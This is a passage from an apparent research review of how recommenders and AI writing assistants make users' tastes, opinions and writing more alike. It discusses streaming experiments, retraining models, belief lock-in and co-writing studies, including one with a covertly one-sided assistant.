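The podcast experiment provides better evidence of causation. Holtz and colleagues also looked at plays that began outside the home screen, where both groups saw the same things. The treatment group's range was 3.31% lower than the other group's there, and 17.70% lower on the home screen. Differences between listeners rose on the home screen but not significantly elsewhere. Holtz and colleagues suggest that personalized recommendations may affect preferences, and cite a news experiment by Claussen, Peukert and Sen in which personalization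 also narrowed what people read in sections that were not personalized.

A simpler explanation for the podcast results is that someone who discovers a show on the recommended shelf may return to it later through search or her library, even if her tastes haven't changed. The log then includes a search that the recommender helped cause, so algorithmic confounding can affect even searches.

### Range and likeness compared

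The table keeps each user's range separate from the likeness between users.

| Study | Comparison | Range within a user | Likeness between users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and Hosanagar | Recommendations against none; randomized, two weeks | No consistent change | No direct measure; sales more concentrated |
| Holtz and colleagues | Personal picks against popular podcasts; randomized, two weeks | 11.51% lower | Lower; differences up 5.96% |
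| Hosanagar and colleagues | Early against later adopters of an add-on; observational, two months before and after | Wider; more artists per user | Higher; pairs sharing an artist up 23 points relative to later adopters, or 10 at equal volume |
| *Streaming Services and the Homogenization of Music Consumption* | Adoption of Spotify; observational | Larger set of music | Lower after adjustment for the larger set |
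| Anderson and colleagues | Algorithm-driven against user-driven listening; observational, with a one-year follow-up | Narrower in algorithm-driven listening | No direct measure |

The variety of what each user consumed and the similarity between users both fell in the podcast experiment and both rose in the iTunes study. The two moved together partly because a person who tries more things has more chances to overlap with someone else. A company that widens each user's range, hoping to free people from a "filter bubble" (a recommender's tendency to show them only what they already like), may therefore make its users more alike.

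### Retraining and unusual users

The iTunes users chose to install the add-on, and some may have done so just as a growing interest in music led them to buy more widely. Comparing them with people who installed it later and matching the two groups on library size and past downloads both help, but neither can rule out this explanation, which Hosanagar and colleagues consider unlikely. The retail and podcast experiments avoided the problem by assigning users at random, but each lasted only two weeks.

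A two-week experiment leaves little time for retraining. Spotify did not update the podcast recommendations during its experiment. The retailer updated its recommender every three days, so early purchases could affect later suggestions, but this allowed only four or five updates, compared with roughly ninety rounds of retraining in Chaney and colleagues' simulation. The recommender also used data from the whole site, where most visitors in the experiment saw no recommendations, which probably weakened any feedback. Neither experiment compared a retrained recommender with an unchanged one.

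It is also hard to tell from the averages how recommendations affect unusual users. Hosanagar and colleagues came closest to measuring this when they sorted users into five clusters by the artists they had bought. At equal volume, pairs from the same cluster grew no closer than the later adopters did, while pairs from different clusters did grow closer. People whose purchases had been far apart therefore converged the most, but two such people need not be unusual, as with a fan of mainstream country and a fan of mainstream pop. A better test would sort people before the experiment by how far their tastes are from the population average, then report the effect separately for each group.

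In a separate randomized experiment, Anderson and colleagues found that recommendations were more effective for listeners with narrow tastes. Conformity may therefore vary considerably between users, although narrow tastes are not necessarily unusual.

Unusual users may also leave. Hosanagar and colleagues included only people who had kept the add-on until the end of the study. Anderson and colleagues found that among Spotify's least active listeners, those who listened to a narrow range of music quit over the following year at a rate 30 percentage points above the platform's average, compared with 5 points for those with a wide range. They don't claim that range was the cause. But if a recommender drives away the people it serves worst, the remaining users will look more alike even though nobody's behavior has changed, and the next model will learn mostly from them.

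### From recommenders to assistants

The control group in the podcast experiment resembles people who accept an assistant's default output, because a list of popular podcasts and a brisk, friendly email both reflect what most people like. On Spotify, recommendations based on even indirect evidence of listeners' tastes, taken from their music, made their podcast choices less alike than the popular list did. An assistant that learns from each user's past writing should likewise make people's writing less alike than one that gives everyone the default, though their writing might still be more alike than if they had written without help.

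The effect of volume is less likely to carry over to AI assistants. More than half of the extra overlap among the iTunes users arose because they drew more songs from a shared catalog. Emails don't come from a catalog, and sending more of them doesn't by itself make people write more alike. A study of assistants would have to compare style or content, and heavier use would be a weaker explanation for any convergence.

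A recommender ranks items that already exist, whereas an assistant writes new ones. An obscure album that is ranked badly is still available to anyone who looks for it, and in the retail experiment even the less popular products gained sales. An assistant can in principle write an email that suits one person exactly, which no catalog can guarantee, but the long, dry email exists only if the user writes it or gets the assistant to. People who all accept the assistant's default also get less variety than listeners who all play the same ten albums, because their text comes from one model rather than ten artists.

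Users can tell an assistant what to change, for example by asking for longer sentences and no pleasantries, whereas a skipped song leaves it unclear whether the listener dislikes the artist or is just in the wrong mood. In the shrinkage formula, such an instruction is an observation with very little noise. If its noise variance were 0.25 instead of the earlier example's 4, one instruction would count as much as sixteen ordinary choices. The population prior would then lose its influence much sooner, provided that the user bothers to give the instruction and the system retains it.

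The logs also differ, because a music recommender's log records plays of songs that the recommender didn't make, whereas a writing assistant's log includes drafts that the model wrote and the user accepted. The next model may learn from those drafts as if the user had written them.

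## Models of assistants retrained on their users

When developers train an assistant on text that it helped to write, its influence carries over into the next version. Researchers can simulate this process for hundreds of rounds with a mathematical model, but they must assume how strongly users conform and whose text the developers train on.

Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen build such a model in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*. They describe a writer's style as a set of proportions over linguistic features, such as particular words, sentence constructions and connecting phrases. Each writer has a preferred style, which never changes, and a current style, which is how she actually writes. Every time she uses the assistant, her current style shifts:

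new style = (1 − α) × current style + α × [(1 − λ) × preferred style + λ × model's style]

Here α sets how fast her habits change, and λ is her conformity. In the personalized version, each user has her own copy of the model, which developers update after every step:

new model = β × old model + (1 − β) × [ρ × her style + (1 − ρ) × average style]

The old model keeps a share β of its influence, and ρ is the share of the new data that comes from the user alone. α and β affect how quickly the process settles, while the point where it settles depends on conformity, ρ and what people prefer.

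These equations assume that users conform at a constant rate and that the model learns directly from the style they end up using. If both assumptions hold, the equations can show how much difference between users remains.

### One assistant for everyone

In the simplest case, everyone uses the same model and it never changes. Each user's writing settles at a mixture of her own preference, with weight 1 − λ, and the model's style, with weight λ. The algebra also works for a score on a single scale, such as the earlier one for writing style. Suppose conformity λ is 0.5, two users prefer 2 and −1, and the model writes at 0.8. The users settle at 1.4 and −0.1, so their writing is 1.5 apart, half the distance between their preferences.

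Suppose the developers retrain this shared model on what all its users write. If the average preference is 0 and everyone conforms equally, the model drifts from 0.8 to 0, and the two users settle at 1 and −0.5, still 1.5 apart. Thejaswi and colleagues prove that, for any number of users with equal conformity, retraining moves the norm without changing the spread.

Chaney and colleagues found more homogenization with repeated retraining, but the recommender they trained only once probably lost influence over users because it couldn't rank new items. A writing assistant that is never retrained keeps its full influence. It already homogenizes writing as much as a retrained one would, so comparing the two reveals little about how either compares with no assistant.

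### What a personalized assistant preserves

A personalized model follows its user part of the way. Once everything has settled, and with the population average at 0, two conditions hold:

her style = (1 − λ) × her preference + λ × her model's style

her model's style = ρ × her style

Putting the second into the first gives the share of her distinctiveness that she retains:

her style / her preference = (1 − λ) / (1 − ρλ)

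With λ and ρ both at 0.5, a user keeps 0.5/0.75, or two thirds, of her preference. If she prefers 2, her writing settles at 1.33 and her model settles at 0.67. If ρ is 0, she keeps half and writes at 1, as she would with a shared model. If ρ is 1, she keeps all of it, because her writing always moves some way toward her preference and the model comes to match her writing.

A developer could easily understate this problem. The user's writing in the log is at 1.33, so the model appears to miss her style by 0.67, but it misses her underlying preference by twice as much, 1.33.

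Even almost complete personalization may not preserve the distinctiveness of people who conform heavily. With conformity at 0.9 and ρ at 0.9, a user retains only 0.1/0.19, or 53%, of her distinctiveness, because the remaining tenth of the training data comes from everyone. With conformity at 0.5 and the same ρ, she would retain 91%.

Thejaswi and colleagues also simulated 100 writers with ten linguistic features, drawing each writer's preferences and conformity at random. They ran the simulation 100 times, for 200 steps each. They measured diversity as the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between pairs of writers, which is zero when two writers use every feature in the same proportions. Diversity fell from about 0.175 to 0.057 with ρ at 0, and to 0.171 with ρ at 1.

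Most of the increase in diversity came when ρ was above two thirds. At two thirds, diversity was about 0.095, only a third of the way from the lower figure to the higher one. The personalized models were also much more alike than their users, with a diversity of about 0.041. Shrinkage produces the same pattern.

Diversity also fell below its final level around the fifth step and then partly recovered. Every personalized model began as a copy of the same base model, so the models pulled all the writers toward the same point before adapting to each one. A real experiment that ended during such a dip would overstate the lasting loss of diversity. Thejaswi and colleagues warn against treating their parameters as estimates of real behavior, so the fifth step doesn't correspond to any particular number of weeks.

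### Who sets the norm

People probably differ a great deal in how much they conform to the assistant, and this changes what a retrained shared model learns. The model's final style is an average of users' preferences, weighted by 1 − λ for each user, so users who conform less have more influence on it.

Suppose nine users prefer 0 and one prefers 10. If all ten have conformity of 0.5, the model settles at 1. If the unusual user ignores the assistant completely but her writing still goes into the training data, the model settles at 1.82. If her conformity is 0.9, it settles at 0.22. An unusual user who mostly accepts the drafts loses both her own style and her influence over the default. She might also drop out of the data, like the users with very rare tastes in Castro and colleagues' model.

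The rule that retraining doesn't change the spread also fails when users conform unequally. In the simulation, a diversity measure based on squared distances ended at 0.067 for the retrained shared model, 0.083 for the fixed one and 0.107 for personalized ones. When Thejaswi and colleagues gave everyone the same conformity, the gap between the two shared models disappeared on this measure. The fixed model's style was chosen at random, so it was usually off-center from what users preferred. Strong conformers moved close to it while the others moved less, which raised the measured diversity. A retrained model moves toward the middle of its users, and the conformers follow it. Some of the diversity under the fixed model therefore had little value, because it only reflected how far some people had moved from what they liked.

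### When users choose how much to conform

So far λ has been a fixed trait. Thejaswi and colleagues also let writers choose it, in a game with one fixed shared model. A writer gains legibility by matching the model's norm (with weight b), pays for departing from her own style (weight c) and values being different from other writers (weight θ). If all writers have the same weights and b is greater than θ, each does best with conformity of

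λ = (b − θ) / (b − θ + c)

The conformity level that is best for the group comes from the same formula with 2θ in place of θ, or is zero if the result would be negative. The two levels differ because a writer who stays distinctive also makes everyone else more distinctive by comparison, and she ignores that benefit to them. With b at 3 and both c and θ at 1, writers choose conformity of 0.67 when 0.5 would be better for them all, so they keep a third of their distinctiveness instead of half. Diversity, measured by squared distances, would be 2.25 times as high at the group's best level. Thejaswi and colleagues call this ratio the price of monoculture.

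The result depends on writers caring about being different. If they don't (θ = 0), their individual choices are also best for the group and the convergence is useful standardization, which may be roughly the case for replies to clients. The result also assumes that each writer departs from the norm in a different direction. If two writers share a quirk and one of them gives it up, the other may stand out more.

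### Repeated retraining with shrinkage

Thejaswi and colleagues keep ρ constant, but in a system that uses shrinkage, the weight on a user's own data would fall as users' recorded behavior became more alike. In the illustrative calculation below, which is not from their paper, the shrinkage weight w replaces ρ, and developers re-estimate the prior variance from recorded behavior in every round.

Suppose users' preferences have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, conformity is 0.5, and the data on each user in a round have a noise variance of 1. In the earlier example, this is as much information as four observations would give. Let s be the spread of recorded behavior, measured as a standard deviation, so that s starts at 1. Each round has two steps:

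w = s² / (s² + 1)

retained share = 0.5 / (1 − 0.5w)

In the first round, w is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5, and the retained share is 0.5/0.75 = 0.67, as before. Developers now see a spread of 0.67 in the log (a variance of 0.44) and conclude that users differ less than they had thought. In the second round, w therefore falls to 0.44/1.44 = 0.31, and the retained share falls to 0.5/0.846 = 0.59.

The spread after the second round depends on whether users' preferences have changed. If they haven't, the spread equals the retained share, 0.59. If users' first-round behavior has become their new preference, they keep 0.59 of a spread that had already fallen to 0.67, which leaves 0.39.

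| Round | w, fixed preferences | Spread, fixed preferences | w, changing preferences | Spread, changing preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 1 | – | 1 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.00 | 0.03 |

If users' preferences stay fixed, the process stops when a round leaves the spread, s, unchanged. Combining the two steps gives s = (s² + 1)/(s² + 2), or s³ − s² + 2s − 1 = 0, whose only real solution is about 0.57. A user who prefers 2 ends up writing at 1.14, while her model writes at 0.28.

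The loop does real but limited damage here. If developers had kept their original estimate of the prior variance, the spread would have stayed at 0.67, so re-estimating it reduces the spread by another tenth of its original value. Even a model that ignored individuals entirely could not reduce the spread below 0.5, because users with conformity of 0.5 always give half the weight to their own preferences. Most of the loss comes from conformity to a partly personalized model, and most of it occurs in the first round.

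When preferences change, the spread has no such floor. Each round multiplies it by (s² + 1)/(s² + 2), which is always below 1 and approaches one half as users become more alike, so the spread tends to zero. By the sixth round, the user who started at 2 prefers 0.05, so treating her as average is almost accurate.

With sixteen times as much data on each user, the spread settles at 0.94 if preferences are fixed. If users' behavior becomes their preference, the extra data only slows the loss. After six rounds, 0.62 of the spread is left instead of 0.03, but it still eventually falls to zero.

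The calculation leaves out random error in the model's estimates of individuals, some of which would carry over into their behavior. Including this error would raise the fixed-preference result to about 0.59, but the spread would still vanish in the other case.

Assuming that preferences change completely in every round is extreme. If a user's preference instead moved only a tenth of the way toward her behavior each round, the spread of preferences would shrink by about 3% in the first round and by close to 5% a round later on. It would still approach zero, but more slowly, because nothing in the calculation pulls preferences back. Real users have old habits, and they read and talk to people who aren't using the assistant. Even a weak pull from these influences would preserve some differences between users, provided it was different for each person.

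*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) studies a related process in which developers retrain a model on outputs users have selected, sometimes mixed with fixed reference data, while users' preferences drift toward the updated model. The paper describes preferences with a single vector, so it addresses how a model and its users influence each other but does not track differences between users. In the illustration above, retraining alone left more than half of the spread intact, which suggests that preference drift matters more for homogenization than retraining does.

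### False beliefs and double counting

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that language models and their users can reinforce each other's beliefs until a whole population settles on a false one. They think personalizing models would merely replace one large echo chamber with many small ones.

Their formal model has N participants, an AI and N − 1 users, who all try to estimate the same unknown quantity. In every round, each participant takes a new measurement with some random error. Each participant forms a private estimate from its own measurements, and its confidence in that estimate grows steadily as it takes more of them. The AI also exchanges overall estimates with every user, but users do not communicate with one another. Each participant combines the estimates it receives with its private one, giving more weight to those held with more confidence.

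Users mistakenly treat the AI's answer as independent evidence when part of it came from them. Suppose ten users each start with one unit of confidence. The AI discounts each user's report by half and adds up the results, which gives it 10 × 0.5 = 5 units. Each user then discounts the AI's confidence by half and gains 2.5 units. The same original evidence counts for 6.25 units after a second round trip and 15.6 after a third. New measurements add only one unit per round, so they soon make no difference, and the group's early errors become permanent.

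If the AI's trust in each user is λ₁ and each user's trust in the AI is λ₂, a round trip multiplies confidence by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. These are degrees of trust in someone's evidence, which is different from the conformity that Thejaswi and colleagues call λ. Qiu and colleagues show that the beliefs approach the truth when the product is 1 or less. Above 1, the probability that they do so is zero. In 15 numerical runs with the product at 1.1, every run ended at a false value. At 0.9 the runs approached the truth. At exactly 1 they still tended toward it, but with too much confidence. (As printed, the theorem refers to the private estimates, which would approach the truth anyway. The proof concerns the combined ones.)

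With 100 users, trust only slightly above 0.1 in each direction is enough to cross the threshold. Qiu and colleagues call this a relatively weak condition, but how weak it is depends on how the AI combines users' reports. In their model, the AI adds up the confidence of all its users, so it becomes more certain as their number grows. If it instead gave all users together the weight of one person, λ₁ would be 1/(N − 1), and the condition would become λ₂ > 1. Users would then have to trust the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust in each individual tends to fall as a group grows, so the threshold may be harder to reach than the formula implies.

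The theorem also doesn't establish how wrong the group will be. If a thousand users' early measurements are accurate on average, the group could settle on a value very close to the truth and still count as locked in, because its estimate would never improve.

### One hundred simulated opinions

Qiu and colleagues then simulated opinions as sentences instead of numbers. They used GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, to simulate 100 people with opinions taken from a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. The same model simulated an "authority" that had access to the group's opinions. In each round, every simulated person consulted the authority and restated their own view in fewer than ten words. Another model scored each view from 0 to 1, with the two ends representing opposite extremes.

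One of the four topics was whether people would remember Ruth Bader Ginsburg, a US Supreme Court justice, as having failed her own ideals because she didn't step down after her second cancer diagnosis. The agents' initial opinions formed two camps and averaged near 0.5. After 200 rounds, nearly all were around 0.9. The agents converged near one extreme or the other on all four topics, and Qiu and colleagues report the same outcome across eight runs.

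A published transcript contains an example of double counting. One agent began with the opinion that Ginsburg's choice to stay on was selfish, and the authority returned the same sentence word for word. The agent called this confirmation and moved to the stronger claim that she had failed her ideals.

But the instructions made convergence likely. The prompts described the authority as an expert that the agents trusted to some degree. They also required the authority to choose one of the existing opinions, so an opinion could die out by chance and was then unlikely to return. Agents had to take an unambiguous stance, which may explain why the groups ended near the extremes. A single model also wrote all the answers. Running the same agents with an authority whose opinion never changed would help separate the effect of the feedback loop from that of deferring to an expert.

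The simulation doesn't test the theorem either, because the theorem applies only when there is a true value that new measurements can reveal. There is no such value for whether someone's decision was selfish, and the simulated agents received no new evidence.

### Small echo chambers and different users

Qiu and colleagues base their claim about personalization on the fact that lock-in can occur with any number of participants, but under their formula it is harder with fewer. For one user and one personal model, N is 2 and the condition is λ₁λ₂ > 1, so at least one of them must trust the other's evidence more than its own. This could happen, because a personal model may learn very strongly from its only user. If λ₁ were 2 and λ₂ were 0.6, the product would be 1.2, which is over the threshold. But trust of 0.1 in each direction, which is right at the threshold in a group of 100 users, would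 give a product of only 0.01.

Suppose that 100 users get locked in, each with her own model. Each user and her model would settle on a different value, because each user had different early measurements. They would fail to find the truth, and would probably do worse than if all the users had pooled their evidence, but the users would not have become more alike. Small echo chambers are compatible with the finding that personalization preserves diversity, because Qiu and colleagues measure success by distance from a fact, while Thejaswi and colleagues measure the distance between writers.

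Other people's evidence is a reason to change one's mind about a fact, but not about a matter of taste. Other users' emails can help a model guess what the woman who writes dry sentences likes, but they give her no reason to like it. An assistant that learned only from her would be ideal for preserving her style but a poor source of medical information.

The worry about small echo chambers still partly applies to tastes. A fully personalized model brings a user back to her preferred style only if that preference survives the early period, when the model still writes like everyone else's. If she comes to like the default style during that period, the model will learn the new preference and reinforce it. Other users would have moved toward the same default, so some homogenization would become permanent even though each model now learns from one person.

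Researchers also disagree about whether smaller systems are worse for beliefs. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models people who each receive one piece of evidence at the start, then repeatedly average their beliefs with those of the people they listen to and with an AI's output. The AI trains on the population's current beliefs. Everyone eventually agrees, with or without the AI, so the paper measures how far the consensus lies from the average of the original evidence.

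If the AI updates slowly, developers can choose training weights that bring the consensus closer to the evidence across a wide range of social networks. If it updates too quickly, almost no choice of weights works across all of them, because the AI feeds people's beliefs back to them before their errors have evened out. When a majority and a minority each listen mostly to their own group, training mainly on the majority harms the consensus more as the groups become more segregated. Giving the minority extra weight can help at moderate segregation, but it may overcorrect when segregation is high.

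Acemoglu and colleagues find that several local systems, each trained on people who are informed about a particular topic, improve learning in every environment they consider. Replacing them with one global system makes learning worse on at least one topic. This is evidence that a smaller system need not be an echo chamber. However, each local system combines evidence from many people, which a personal assistant trained on a single user cannot do.

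## Experiments on what assistants do to people's choices

In the last section's models, the researcher picks the level of conformity. An experiment can measure something close to it by randomly assigning some people to see a system's output, then comparing what they write, rate or believe with what people who don't see it write, rate or believe. These outcomes are easy to confuse. People may accept a sentence without adopting the opinion in it, and an opinion they state a few minutes after using an assistant may be gone by the next day. A change in underlying preference would have to appear later, when they write or choose without the assistant.

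### Ratings that follow the number on the screen

In the earliest of these experiments, *Is seeing believing?* (2003), people rated films they had rated before. Their ratings were fairly consistent when they saw no prediction. When the researchers displayed a "predicted" rating one point above or below a person's earlier one, the new rating tended to move in the same direction. Users followed predictions whether or not the predictions were accurate, although they could also detect systems that manipulated the predictions.

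People may remember an old film only vaguely, which makes them easier to sway. In *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues therefore tested 206 people who had just watched an episode of a little-known sitcom for the first time. Before rating the episode, most saw a made-up system rating of either 1.5 or 4.5 out of 5, and 29 saw none.

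*Understanding the Implications of Recommender Systems on Our Views and Behaviors*, by Adomavicius and colleagues, reports that people who saw the high number rated the episode higher than people who saw the low one, mainly because the low number pulled ratings down. Showing the number before or after the episode made no significant difference. A number shown afterward can't change how someone experienced the episode, so it probably affects how they turn a loose impression into a rating. When the researchers described the system as an early version they were still testing, the high and low numbers no longer produced significantly different ratings.

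In another experiment, participants rated jokes while seeing predicted ratings that the researchers had raised or lowered by up to 1.5 points. A one-point change in the prediction moved the participant's rating by 0.35 points on average. The effect was linear, as *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* also reports, so small errors in a prediction shift ratings in proportion to their size.

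Suppose a woman would rate a film 4.5 without help, and a system with little data on her predicts 3.5. She would then rate it about 4.15, so the recorded error would be 0.65 instead of the true error of 1. Her conformity in the earlier formula for a personalized assistant would be 0.35. If half of the model's new data came from her alone, she would keep 0.65/0.825, or 79%, of her distinctiveness, compared with two thirds at a conformity of 0.5. This is only a rough guide to assistants, because changing a draft takes more work than changing a rating with one click.

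Many shops display the average rating from other customers. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding effects of personalized vs. aggregate ratings on user preferences*, found that these averages biased people's ratings about as much as personalized predictions did. When people saw both, the personalized prediction had most of the influence, and the two effects were not additive.

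*Effects of Personalized and Aggregate Top-N Recommendation Lists on User Preference Ratings*, by Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, reports three laboratory experiments in which seeing a list of top recommendations did not discernibly bias how people rated items. A list may still steer someone toward a film, but her rating of it afterward is a better record of her own taste than one she gives while seeing a predicted rating, which can bias hers.

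### Posts written with a one-sided assistant

A writing assistant can influence a sentence while the user is still composing it. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people in the US to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A control group of 507 wrote alone. The others had an assistant, run on OpenAI's older GPT-3 language model, that offered to continue their text whenever they paused. In one group, hidden instructions made the assistant argue that social media is good for society, and in the other, that it is bad.

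The researchers had to repeat the instruction just before each writer's latest sentence, because otherwise the model tended to go along with writers who argued strongly for the opposite view. An ordinary assistant would presumably follow its user more often than this one did.

Independent judges labeled the opinion in each sentence. People with the favorable assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good, and people with the critical one were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. On a scale from −1 for bad to 1 for good, each assistant moved the average post by about 0.29, or half a standard deviation.

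Convenience explains some of this. The shift was 0.38 among people who finished in less than 160 seconds and 0.20 among those who took four to six minutes. But accepting suggestions also saves time, so some people may have finished quickly because they relied on the assistant. Few participants let the assistant write the post for them. On average, they wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestions and accepted 11.5% of sentences whole. About a quarter accepted no suggestions, and one in ten took more than three quarters of the post from the model.

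A few minutes later, participants answered a survey without the assistant. Of those who had written with the favorable assistant, 45% said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. The two assistants shifted survey answers by 0.22 and 0.19 standard deviations, less than half the shift in the posts.

Many participants did not notice the assistant's slant. Of those whose views it contradicted, 30% noticed that the suggestions were unbalanced, and more than half agreed that they were balanced and reasonable. Only about 20% of this group thought that the assistant had influenced their argument. Its effect was present from the first sentence of the post and did not grow, so gradual persuasion by good arguments is an unlikely explanation. Jakesch and colleagues suggest that people may partly infer their opinions from what they have just written.

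An assistant makes people more alike when those who start further from the model's position move further toward it. A shift in the average is not enough, because if everyone moved the same distance in the same direction, the differences between them would be unchanged. Suppose one writer starts at a distance of 1 from the model and another, on the same side, at a distance of 3. If both have a conformity of 0.5, they end at 0.5 and 1.5, and the gap between them falls from 2 to 1. If the distant writer has a conformity of only 0.1, she ends at 2.7, and the gap grows to 2.2.

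It is realistic to assume that a writer whose views are far from the assistant's will resist its suggestions when she can see that she disagrees. In the social media experiment, people whose views probably matched the assistant's accepted more of its suggestions than people with opposing views did. This evidence is weak because the researchers asked participants about their prior views only at the end of the study, after the assistant had somewhat affected their answers. But if the pattern is real, models in which every user conforms equally overstate homogenization on matters of opinion.

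### The same suggestions for Indian and American writers

Disagreement may be harder to notice in matters of style. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) reports an experiment with 60 Indians and 58 Americans who had always lived in their own country. Each wrote four short texts in English, three about a favorite food, public figure and festival, and one asking a boss for two weeks' leave. The researchers randomly assigned people in both countries to write alone or with GPT-4o, which suggested up to ten words at a time.

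The model made American suggestions by default, without being instructed to. The first food it suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. It switched to Indian suggestions once the writer had typed enough Indian context, so writers could change the suggestions by revealing more about themselves.

Indian participants mostly ignored the model's suggestions when choosing what to write about. None wrote about the first celebrity it suggested. Five of the 36 participants with suggestions wrote about Christmas, compared with three of the 24 without them, which is nearly the same share. Sushi appeared in three essays written with suggestions and in none written without them. Among participants with suggestions, 44% chose an Indian public figure, compared with 54% of those without. These numbers are too small to show that the model changed anyone's choice.

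Their wording changed more. The researchers measured similarity by converting each essay into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and comparing the lists. The average similarity between Indian and American essays on the same topic rose from 0.48 without suggestions to 0.54 with them, or by 0.44 standard deviations. Similarity also rose within each country, by 0.26 standard deviations among Indians and 0.33 among Americans.

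To find out which group's writing had changed, Agarwal and colleagues compared people writing with suggestions in each country to people writing alone in the other. With suggestions, Indians' writing was 0.22 standard deviations more similar to that of unaided Americans, and Americans' writing was 0.12 standard deviations more similar to that of unaided Indians. This could mean that both groups moved toward the model's style, and that this style was closer to American writing from the start. On lexical diversity, the share of different words in a text, only the Indian average changed, and it ended up matching the American average.

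The leave requests most closely resemble the work of an assistant that drafts emails, because they mention no festivals or local dishes that would reveal the writer's country. The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell which country a request came from. It was right 82.9% of the time for emails people wrote alone and 60% of the time for emails written with suggestions. The two sets were small, with 53 emails in one and 65 in the other. Better grammar probably does not explain the drop in accuracy, because the suggestions did not significantly reduce grammatical errors in Indian texts.

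The descriptions also lost detail. One Indian participant, writing without suggestions about Diwali, the Hindu festival of lights, mentioned worshiping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps. Another, who had suggestions, wrote about lights, sweets, family gatherings and joyous celebrations. These are different people, so the comparison only illustrates the kind of change the researchers found when they read the essays. Both participants chose Diwali, so a log of topics alone would show no homogenization.

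Writers further from the model's norm relied more on its suggestions. Suggestions supplied 53% of the characters in the average Indian text and 42% in the average American one, although Indian participants also edited suggestions slightly more often. They may have found suggestions in English more useful than native speakers did. In the social media experiment, by contrast, being further from the norm seems to have made people more resistant. Such users may therefore keep their own opinions, or their own choice of favorite actor, while accepting wording they would not have chosen.

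The statistics make the result look more certain than it is. For texts written alone, Agarwal and colleagues compared every Indian essay with every American essay on the same topic, which gave 2,784 pairs from only 53 people. Pairs that share a writer are not independent, but the significance tests treat them as if they were. The study also compares countries, so it doesn't show what happened to individuals with uncommon styles within each country. Still, it comes closer than the other experiments here to testing whether a shared default pulls people toward a norm that is not theirs.

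### Heavy and light use of a chatbot

People can also have an assistant write whole paragraphs for them. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 native English speakers in the US to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They gave 55 of them, chosen at random, access to GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, to use however they liked. Twelve of the 55 refused to generate any of the essay with it. The researchers classed the 28 people who generated less than 40% of their text, including those 12, as light users and the other 27 as heavy users.

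The share of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher among heavy chatbot users than in the control group. Heavy users' essays were also much more alike in meaning than those by people without the chatbot. They contained about half as many pronouns because they argued less from personal experience. Light users' essays were about as varied as the control group's.

Heavy users rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice than the control group rated theirs. But they were about as satisfied with their essays and reported just as much difficulty writing them. The woman with the dry sentences is in a similar position, and a system that logged satisfaction would record both cases as successes.

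But people chose how much to use the chatbot, so heavy users and the control group were not randomly assigned. Abdulhai and colleagues cite research finding that students who struggled with writing were more likely to adopt AI text wholesale. Such people might have written more neutral essays even without the chatbot. Suppose the chatbot has no effect, and half of all participants have little to say on the topic and take no side 60% of the time, while the rest take no side 20% of the time. The control group would then write 40% neutral essays. If everyone with little to say became a heavy user, 60% of heavy users' essays would be neutral, 1.5 times the control group's share.

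If selection alone explained the heavy users' results, the light users would be the people with more to say, and their essays should differ from the control group's in the opposite direction from the heavy users' essays. But the light users scored about the same as the control group on voice and creativity. This suggests that the chatbot had some effect, though the sample is too small to be sure. A fairer estimate would compare all 55 people who had access to the chatbot with all 45 who did not. If light use changed nothing, that difference would be about half as large as the one for heavy users alone.

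The same researchers tested whether writers keep their voice when they write an essay themselves and ask a model only for corrections. They used 86 essays on self-driving cars that students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT, and then revised after feedback from an expert. The researchers gave the original drafts and the same feedback to three recent models and compared the models' revisions with the students' own.

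The students made small changes in many different directions. All three models made larger changes that moved the essays in a common direction, even when the researchers asked only for minimal edits or grammar corrections. Minimal edits removed 31% to 56% of the pronouns. In one example, a student concluded that the country was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars, and a grammar edit added that the country should wait until it could introduce them efficiently and get their full benefits.

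No student saw these revisions, so the test shows what a writer would get if she accepted every change. A careful writer would probably have rejected the new conclusion but might have overlooked the missing pronouns.

### Five days with a personalized adviser

The writing experiments did not give people an assistant that had learned from their earlier work. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) varied personalization, but for advice instead of writing. In this Google DeepMind study, 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot received summaries of each person's earlier conversations. Another group's chatbot received a profile from a long survey each person had filled in beforehand. The control group's chatbot had no information about the user.

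The two personalized groups rated their chatbots as much more tailored to them than the third group did. But over the five days, all three groups came to see their chatbot as more competent and more useful, felt closer to it and reported more intimate conversations. Personalization made no significant difference to any of these changes. The researchers conclude that repeated exposure mattered more than personalization. Since everyone in the study used a chatbot, they could not compare this exposure with another activity, such as writing about relationships in a diary for five days.

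After the first session, both personalized groups reported being less willing to follow the chatbot's advice than the control group, by 0.35 standard deviations with memory and 0.41 with the survey profile. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot may put people off if it seems to know things about them too early. That can't be the whole explanation, because on the first day the memory group's chatbot had no earlier conversations to draw on. The researchers acknowledge that its instructions on how to personalize may have caused the difference.

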